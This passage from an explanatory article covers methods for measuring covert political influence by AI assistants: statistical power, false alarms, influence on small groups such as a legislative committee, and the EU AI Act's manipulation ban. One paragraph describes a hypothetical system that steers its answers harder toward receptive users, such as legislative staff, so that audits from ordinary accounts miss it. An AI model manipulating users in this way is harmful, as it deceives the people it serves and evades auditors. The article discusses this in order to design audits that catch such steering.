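An experiment measures the effect on people who used the assistant, so the researcher must convert a limit for the whole population into one for users. A 1-point shift across the electorate requires a 2.5-point shift among users if 40% of voters ask the assistant about politics, and a 12.5-point shift if 8% do. Ruling out 2.5 points takes about 6,800 people per group, while ruling out 12.5 points takes only about 270. A small experiment can therefore show that an assistant is unlikely to have swung a close election, provided that few voters consult it and those who do don't pass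 its influence on to others.

A provider has a reason to set the limit high, so that its assistant passes easily, and a critic has a reason to set it low. Readers should look for a justification that doesn't depend on the result, such as one based on the typical margin in recent elections.

### Influence on a few people

Some influence would not show up in any population sample, however large the effect on the people concerned. Suppose a committee of 15 legislators is about to approve the lending rule by 8 votes to 7, and their staff use an assistant to prepare briefings. If the briefings dwell on the rule's paperwork and one supporter changes sides, the rule fails. A poll of 1,000 adults in a country the size of the United States has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of the 15.

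Surveying the committee itself would not help much. Even if all 15 members answered before and after, the researcher could reliably detect only an average shift of about half a standard deviation or larger, and would have no comparison group.

An assistant that suggests story angles to an editor could influence thousands of readers who have never used it. A poll might detect a change in those readers' opinions, but comparing the assistant's users with non-users would miss it, because both groups read the same newspaper.

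An operator could also target such people deliberately. Camargo describes a hypothetical system that steers its answers more strongly for users it classifies as receptive to a frame. If such a system steered only legislative staff, an audit using ordinary accounts would not detect it.

The best evidence in these cases comes from the text. With permission, an auditor could send questions through the staff's own accounts, or compare briefings written before and after the office adopted the assistant and count how many open with costs. To learn whether such briefings sway professionals, a researcher could randomly assign slanted and balanced versions to former staffers or local government officials.

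### Assumptions behind a result

Every finding about covert influence rests on assumptions that may not appear in the published result. Some of these assumptions, if false, make a study miss real influence, some make it find influence that isn't there, and some can do either.

| Assumption | How to check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An unexposed group exists | Ask about earlier use of the assistant, and look for spillover from users to non-users | Hides influence |
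| Effects run in one direction | Measure the spread of opinion, and each person's movement from their starting view | Hides influence |
| The tested version is the deployed one | Repeat some of the questions in the product, from ordinary accounts, around the time of the survey | Hides influence if the deployed version is more slanted; invents it if the tested one is |
| The researcher fixed the baseline beforehand | Read the preregistration, and repeat the comparison with other reasonable baselines | Usually invents influence; hides it if the chosen baseline shares the slant |
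| Answers keep their meaning | Add anchoring vignettes, and check whether respondents wrote their own answers | Either |
| The outcome asked about is the one that moved | Measure positions, importance, feelings and behaviour, with one main outcome named in advance | Hides influence |

Several small failures together can make a strong study weak. An experiment with 800 people per group has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.14 SD. If 40% of the sample had already absorbed the assistant's framing, and 20% of the respondents were AI agents that ignored the text, the measurable effect would shrink to about 0.067 SD (0.14 × 0.6 × 0.8) and the power would fall to about 27%. After a null result, a reader who started with a 20% prior and trusted the planned power would put the chance of an effect at 5%, when it should be about 16%.

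### Findings of influence that isn't there

A false alarm can do as much damage as a miss. A developer who believes it may retrain an assistant that was giving a fair account, and so introduce a slant.

Testing many issues can easily produce a false alarm. If an assistant has no influence on any of 20 issues, a study that tests each at the 5% significance level will find at least one significant effect about 64% of the time, and a press release may mention only that one. With 12 topics, as in Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of six models, the figure is 46%.

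A wide search also lowers the prior probability of an effect on each issue. Suppose an assistant shifts opinion on five issues out of 100, and researchers test all 100 at the 5% significance level with 90% power. They can expect to detect 4.5 real shifts and get 4.75 false alarms, so about half of their positive results will be wrong. To find out which, they need to test those issues again with new participants.

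People can also attribute a trend to AI when it has other causes. In an invented example, five yearly polls put support for the lending rule at 54%, 52%, 51%, 49% and 48%, while the share of adults using chatbots rises from 10% to 20%, 33%, 41% and 49%. The correlation between the two is −0.99, but support would correlate almost as strongly with anything else that rose steadily over those years, such as rents or the average age of the population. The changes from year to year are more informative. Support fell by only 1 point in the year when chatbot use grew fastest, and by 2 points in a year when it grew more slowly. Comparing chatbot users with people who don't use chatbots would be better still.

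Calling a difference from a disputed baseline "bias" is a harder error to catch, because the statistics may be sound. If people who read an assistant's answer support the rule 3 points less than people who read a Wikipedia entry, a larger study will confirm the gap with more certainty. But calling the gap bias still requires a separate argument that Wikipedia's account is the fair one.

### Proof for researchers and developers

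Researchers mostly rely on replication. If a study with 90% power finds an effect and a second study with the same power does too, the probability that the effect is real rises from 82% to about 99%. If the first study was weak, a successful replication at that power raises the probability from 33% to 90%. If the replication of the stronger study fails, the probability falls from 82% to about 32%. These figures assume that the two studies err independently. If both used the same unfair baseline, or the same text that gave away the purpose, the second would probably repeat the first one's mistake. A useful replication therefore changes the texts, the source of participants and the wording of the questions.

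A developer can act on much weaker evidence when deciding whether to audit its own assistant, because an audit costs little compared with leaving a real slant in place. If an audit costs $50,000 and an undetected slant would do $1 million of damage, the audit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a slant exceeds 5%. That chance is 33% after a weak positive result and 19% after a weak null result, so both justify an audit. Only a strong null result, after which the chance is 3%, would justify skipping it. Retraining the assistant should require stronger evidence, since a mistaken correction also does harm.

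### Proof under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that amendments made in July 2026 added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5 but did not change Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the provision. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

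The ban applies only if someone markets or uses a system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

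Suppose a well-run experiment finds that an assistant's default answer lowers support for the lending rule by 7 points compared with an encyclopedia entry. Because readers were assigned a text at random, at least 7 in 100 answered differently because of the assistant, apart from sampling error. This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it leaves most of the legal test open.

The experiment does not show that the assistant used a prohibited technique. Framing comes closest to misdirection, which the guidelines list among subliminal techniques. Misdirection means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. The guidelines also cite a consumer-law judgment that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so an operator can't rely on every sentence being true. But they exclude incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken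 appropriate steps against likely significant harm. This exclusion would probably cover many cases of latent bias.

An average shift also can't show that readers' ability to decide was impaired. The 7 in 100 may have learned something true about costs and reasonably changed their minds. The guidelines require a substantial impact, and even a minor influence can produce a very small *p*-value. Changed survey answers are also not the same as changed decisions, although the guidelines do count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments measured an actual decision, but their chatbots argued for a side.

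The guidelines base the law's "average" person on consumer law, where authorities judge how a typical, reasonably well-informed person would react. This person is not a statistical average, and authorities don't have to prove that a given percentage of people changed their behaviour. If a system tailors its influence to each user, they can examine its effect on specific individuals instead. This matters for the committee's staff because no survey average would represent them.

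Harm is the hardest condition to establish with opinion research. The guidelines mainly list physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and say that each should have material and significant effects on individuals. A borrower whom an assistant steers into a ruinous loan has suffered this kind of harm, but a person who likes the lending rule slightly less has not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

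Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant to how serious a harm is. But if each effect must be significant on its own, many negligible effects can't add up to a breach. Camargo likewise concludes that slight framing effects do not automatically violate Article 5, even if they build up across very many users.

The law requires less proof of causation than a scientific journal does, but much more proof of harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove intent or wait for the distortion to happen. It needs sufficient indications, based on the circumstances and existing scientific knowledge, that distortion is likely. A well-run experiment could provide some of these indications and an audit others, although an AI system's answers alone can't always show where a slant came from. For covert influence on political opinion, however, even a perfectly replicated average shift would usually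 not meet the harm condition.

Other EU rules suit such evidence better. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that the AI Act covers. The Commission's AI Office oversees the companies that make general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. However, researchers at the University of Oxford argue that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act directly addresses subtle influence through AI-edited posts.

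The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened a consultation in November 2026 on updating its election guidelines for these services, with a focus on generative AI. Under a duty to assess risk, an estimated 1-point shift among millions of voters is relevant evidence even if nobody can identify a voter it harmed.
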